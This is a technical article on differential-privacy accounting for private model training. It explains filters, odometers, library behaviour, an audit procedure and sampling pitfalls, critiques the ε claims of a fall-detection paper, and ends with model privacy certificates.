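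Google's dp-accounting package works similarly. According to TensorFlow's *Source code for dp_accounting.rdp.rdp_privacy_accountant*, the package accepts steps with different noise levels and returns the smallest ε over a list of orders. It uses the sharper conversion from RDP, which doesn't bound the privacy loss itself, so its output is not an odometer reading even if the developer restricts it to one order. The same caution applies to JAX Privacy, Google DeepMind's training library, because it relies on dp-accounting.

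Several libraries also support exact accountants, as Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) note in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*. One production tool, documented in NVIDIA's *privacy args*, uses such an accountant as a stopping rule. Its wrapper fixes the noise level and computes ε for one step beyond the planned maximum, so the training code can check whether another step would exceed the budget. The check is valid because only the length of the run can change.

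OpenDP, a general library for private data analysis, has both privacy filters and odometers. In its *Fully Adaptive Composition and Odometers*, an analyst asks for a noisy sum with ε = 2 and a noisy count with ε = 1, and the odometer then reads 3. OpenDP's *Privacy Filters* shows how to cap an odometer. With a budget of ε = 2, the filter allows two counts with ε = 1 each and rejects the third before running it.

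These examples add up ε values, which is far too pessimistic for thousands of gradient steps. OpenDP's only subsampling combinator assumes that the dataset is already a simple random sample from a larger population. It does no sampling itself, so it doesn't provide the Poisson sampling that DP-SGD needs.

| Library | Accepts changing σ and q | Picks the order afterwards | Filter or odometer |
|---|---|---|---|
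| Opacus | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| dp-accounting, Rényi module | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| OpenDP | Each query has its own cost | Not in the documented examples | Both |

An Opacus user can build the order-8 filter with a few lines of code. The accountant accepts a custom list of orders, and a list containing only 8 keeps the order fixed. Before each step, the user adds the proposed step to a copy of the history, computes ε, and runs the step only if the result is within the target. Noised metrics need their own entries in the history. For example, the user can record a count with sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation 50 as a step with a noise multiplier of 50 and a sampling rate of 1.

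### What the printed ε means

If the developer kept to settings and a length fixed in advance, the printed ε is an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee.

If the run stopped early under a planned maximum, the guarantee is still the ε for that maximum. After 600 of the 1,000 steps in the running example (q = 0.01, σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵), the sharper conversion gives an ε of about 1.75 at order 8. A developer who stopped there because of a noisy metric can claim only the planned 2.11 or the odometer reading of 2.18, not 1.75.

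If the developer adapted the noise during the run, the ε the accountant prints describes only the path the run took. The guarantee is the filter's budget, or the ε of a plan whose limits the run never exceeded. Without a filter or such a plan, the developer can only quote an odometer's ε, and only if its Rényi order and δ were fixed in advance.

### An audit in six steps

An auditor needs the training code, the configuration files with their dates, and a log of every step.

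1. **List every decision that could have depended on the data.** These include the stopping point, changes to the noise, batch size or clipping norm, the choice of checkpoint, restarts, and hyperparameters chosen in earlier runs.
2. **Trace each decision to its signal.** It may use public data, the noisy transcript, or a private metric with noise added. If it used a raw private metric, the claim fails here, and the remaining steps can't rescue it.
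3. **Check what the developer fixed before the run.** A filter needs a budget, an order and δ. An odometer needs an order and δ. A dated configuration file is better evidence than a statement in the final report.
4. **Recompute the total from the step logs.** Include the noised metrics, and use only the order fixed in advance.
5. **Match the claim to the tool.** A filter supports the budget as an (ε, δ) guarantee. An odometer supports a bound on the loss of this run.
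6. **Compare the code with the mechanism in the proof.** Check how the code forms batches, whether it clips each example separately, and whether the noise is σ times the clipping norm.

In step 4, an interactive mechanism such as a private threshold test may stay open across hundreds of gradient steps. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) shows that fully adaptive accounting still works in this case, by extending valid filters and odometers to interactive mechanisms that run at the same time. The auditor should see the test's full privacy loss in the log from the moment the test opened.

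Restarts can also make the accountant understate privacy loss. If training crashes at step 700 and resumes from a checkpoint and accountant state saved at step 600, the accountant omits 100 steps whose outputs the developer may have seen. On an untrusted server, an attacker could deliberately restore an old state and repeat the same query with fresh noise until the noise averages out. Kirschte and colleagues prevent this in their boosted-tree system by recording each computation before it starts. After a crash, the system repeats only that computation, with the same random seed, so the repeat reveals nothing new.

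### The fall-detection paper

In May 2026, Sana (2026), in *Class-Aware Adaptive Differential Privacy in Deep Learning for Sensor-Based Fall Detection*, proposed a way to train on wearable-sensor data in which falls are rarer than everyday activities. The method adds less noise to batches that contain more falls. Its noise level for batch b is

$$\sigma_b=\sigma_{\text{base}}(1-\alpha\,\bar y_b),$$

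where ȳ_b is the share of falls in the batch and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the noise responds (here α is not a Rényi order).

The largest value of σ_b is σ_base, reached when a batch has no falls. Sana computes ε from σ_base and calls the result a conservative upper bound. But more noise means a smaller ε, so using the maximum noise understates the privacy loss. A conservative calculation would use the minimum, σ_base(1 − α). The paper gives no value for α, but under its formula, α = 0.5 could double the published ε.

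#### Recomputing the published figures

The formula in the paper is

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{q\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}},$$

with T the number of steps. For fixed q and σ_base, ε therefore grows with the square root of the number of epochs. The paper also plots ε after 10 epochs for each dataset, so it is possible to check the published values by scaling those curves to the epoch of the chosen checkpoint.

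| Dataset | σ_base | Checkpoint epoch | Published ε | ε scaled from the 10-epoch curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SisFall | 0.02 | 47 | 35.09 | 29.3 |
| UP-Fall | 0.05 | 20 | 26.69 | 37.7 |
| MobiAct | 0.05 | 22 | 12.19 | 12.2 |

Only the MobiAct value is consistent. The UP-Fall value matches 10 epochs of training, although the checkpoint comes from epoch 20. The SisFall value is higher than the scaled one, and nothing in the paper explains the difference.

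Sana also reports that the method roughly halves ε on two datasets compared with ordinary DP-SGD, for example from 53.39 to 26.69 on UP-Fall. The adaptive noise can't be the reason, because α doesn't appear in the formula. In that formula, doubling the noise or running a quarter of the epochs halves ε exactly.

The formula itself is a more serious problem. Sana states that the Opacus Rényi accountant computed ε where available, with an approximation as a fallback. The published curves fall in proportion to 1/σ, which fits the formula but not a Rényi accountant at such low noise. For MobiAct, the formula implies about 43,700 training windows and 30,000 steps. At order 1.1, the lowest that Opacus tries by default, the Rényi cost of each step is at least

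$$\frac{1.1}{2(0.05)^2}-\frac{1.1}{0.1}\ln\frac1q\approx 141,$$

so the accountant would return an ε above 4 million.

Rényi accounting is very loose at this noise level, but exact accounting would still give an ε in the thousands, because each example is in 22 batches on average and each appearance adds about 193 to the expected privacy loss.

#### Problems in the mechanism

Even these figures assume that the code runs DP-SGD, but the paper describes a different method. It averages the gradients of a batch and then clips the average, separately for each of the model's parameter arrays. One example with a huge gradient can therefore move an array's clipped average by up to 4, twice the paper's clipping norm of 2, while the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.05. If the code instead clipped each example's gradient before averaging over a batch of 32, the same noise would correspond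 to a noise multiplier of at most 0.8 for a model with one array, and less for a model with several.

The noise level also depends on a forbidden signal, the raw labels in the batch. An observer can estimate σ_b from the spread of the noise across the parameters. With α = 0.5, changing one label in a batch of 32 changes σ_b by at least 1.6%. In a model with a million parameters, that change is more than twenty times the standard error of the estimate, so an attacker who knows the other records could detect it. Accounting with the minimum noise wouldn't solve this, because the proof for Gaussian noise assumes the same σ under both datasets.

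The other audit steps turn up further problems:

- After training, Sana recalculates ε using the epoch of the best checkpoint. This is a plug-in claim, and the paper describes no noise on the score that picked the checkpoint. The estimate made before training, for the full number of epochs, would have been the right kind of figure to report.
- The code reshuffles the data every epoch, whereas a Rényi accountant for DP-SGD normally assumes Poisson sampling.
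- The training examples are short windows of sensor data, and neighbouring windows share half their readings. If MobiAct has 43,700 training windows from 57 people, each person contributed about 770. A guarantee for one window says little about a person.

The published values therefore don't support any differential privacy claim. The developer could pursue the same goal more simply by clipping each gradient and then scaling down the gradients of non-fall examples. Each example's contribution would still be at most C, so the noise could stay constant and the ordinary accounting would apply.

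#### How the boosted-tree system treats unused budget

Kirschte and colleagues also stop training early, but they leave the unused budget for other analyses instead of claiming a smaller privacy loss. They set the budget to the privacy loss of training the maximum number of trees, because an attacker could choose two neighbouring datasets on which early stopping never triggers, and the guarantee has to cover that case.

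An auditor should therefore read the horizontal axis of their plots as spending and take the guarantee from the budget.

### How often improvements hold up

Even with correct accounting, an adaptive method may not be more accurate than a simple one. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, tested 11 recent techniques for private image models. In the original settings, their results were consistent with all 11 papers. With other datasets or model architectures, only 7 of the 11 techniques fully achieved the claimed improvement.

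The study tested accuracy claims, not privacy accounting, so it doesn't estimate how many published ε values are wrong. It does show how an accuracy gain can mislead. The random noise in private training makes results vary between runs, so one lucky run can look like a new record. Bao and Bindschaedler found single-run results, narrow sets of tasks, and missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) among the techniques that disappointed. They recommend comparing a method with its baseline over repeated runs, using paired t-tests and a measure of effect size.

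Sana, the fall-detection paper, supports its accuracy gains with a significance test that treats seven metrics, such as accuracy, precision and recall, as independent observations. All seven are computed from the same predictions, so the small p-values don't show that another training run would give the same ranking. Checking that requires repeated runs.

### Faults that a filter does not repair

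A filter adds up the privacy losses it is given. Its total is wrong if those losses were computed for a different sampling method than the one used in training, or if they compare neighboring datasets in only one direction, even when every budget check works.

#### Shuffled batches

Many data loaders shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches, so every example appears exactly once per epoch. Poisson sampling instead decides independently at each step whether to include each example, so an example may appear several times in an epoch or not at all. The formula for subsampled steps relies on that independence.

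A developer who has already trained on shuffled batches can still prove a privacy bound by counting each epoch as one full-batch step. This works if removing a record leaves an empty place in its batch, because even an attacker who knew the shuffling order would then see that record's gradient in only one noisy sum per epoch. The running example has 10 epochs at σ = 1, which gives μ = √10 and an ε of about 17.9.

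Drawing a fresh batch of fixed size at every step needs another formula. The one in dp-accounting applies to replacing one record with another, which can change the clipped sum by up to 2C, so noise with standard deviation C has a noise multiplier of 0.5. A developer who enters 1 by mistake gets an ε of about 3.6 in the running example, while the correct entry gives about 21. Much of the 21 is slack in the bound, but the formula doesn't prove a smaller ε.

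| How the code forms batches | ε for the running example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | 2.11 | Rényi accounting at order 8 |
| Shuffled epochs | 17.9 | Each epoch counted as one full-batch step |
| Fresh batches of fixed size | 21 | dp-accounting, for a swapped record |

Random allocation uses every example once per epoch without losing the benefit of sampling. It assigns each example independently to one random step of the epoch, so batch sizes vary. Feldman and Shenfeld report that its guarantees for Gaussian noise are slightly better than those of Poisson sampling in nearly all settings, and they provide a fast accountant for it.

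Under random allocation, each example appears only once per epoch, so evidence that it was in an early batch makes it less likely to be in a later one. Because the steps aren't independent draws, a filter can't use the Poisson formula to account for their privacy losses one at a time. The simplest approach is to treat the whole epoch as one mechanism, fix its settings, and deduct its total Rényi privacy loss from the budget before it begins. The developer can then adapt the noise between epochs.

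#### Add and remove directions

An add/remove guarantee needs the larger δ of the two directions. When the dataset without the person is compared against the dataset with them, the loss of a step at q = 0.01 never exceeds about 0.01, however little noise the developer adds. In the opposite direction, a step with almost no noise exposes the person whenever they are in the batch, so δ must be about 0.01. An accountant that computes only the first direction would therefore report a small loss for a step that gives hardly any protection.

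Rounding can cause a subtler error. Numerical accountants put privacy losses on a grid, and rounding every loss up gives a safe bound for one direction (add or remove). Swapping the datasets reverses the sign of the loss, so reusing the same rounded values for the other direction would round its losses down. Feldman and Shenfeld instead split each likelihood ratio between its two neighbouring grid points in a way that preserves the mean. This is valid only when the calculation uses the distribution in the ratio's denominator, so they compute the add direction and derive the remove direction from it.

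An auditor can test an accountant on a single step with σ close to zero. If the accountant returns a small ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, it has probably left out a direction.

### Model certificates

A certificate should state the unit of privacy, the sampling method, and everything the developer fixed in advance. It should also round ε up. The order-8 filter with a budget of 1.0 gives ε = 2.214, so the certificate states 2.22.

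For a filter:

> Before using the training data, the developer fixed the Rényi order at 8, the budget at 1.0 and δ at 10⁻⁵. Training used Poisson sampling and clipped each example's gradient. The developer chose the noise, the sampling rate and the stopping point using only earlier noisy gradients and noised validation counts. A privacy filter checked the privacy loss of every step and count before it ran. The training procedure, including all intermediate outputs, is (2.22, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private for adding or removing one example.

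For an odometer, with 800 steps at σ = 1 followed by 500 at σ = 2:

Before using the training data, the developer fixed Rényi order 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but no budget. Training used Poisson sampling at rate 0.01 and clipped each example's gradient. The developer chose the noise and the stopping point using only earlier noisy gradients. When training stopped, the accumulated Rényi differential privacy (RDP) parameter was 0.774 and the odometer read 2.42. For any one example, the probability that the privacy loss of the full transcript ever exceeded the odometer's reading is at most 10⁻⁵. The reading applies to this run and is not an (ε, δ) guarantee for the training procedure. For the released weights, the developer claims an ex-post RDP parameter of 0.774 at order 8.
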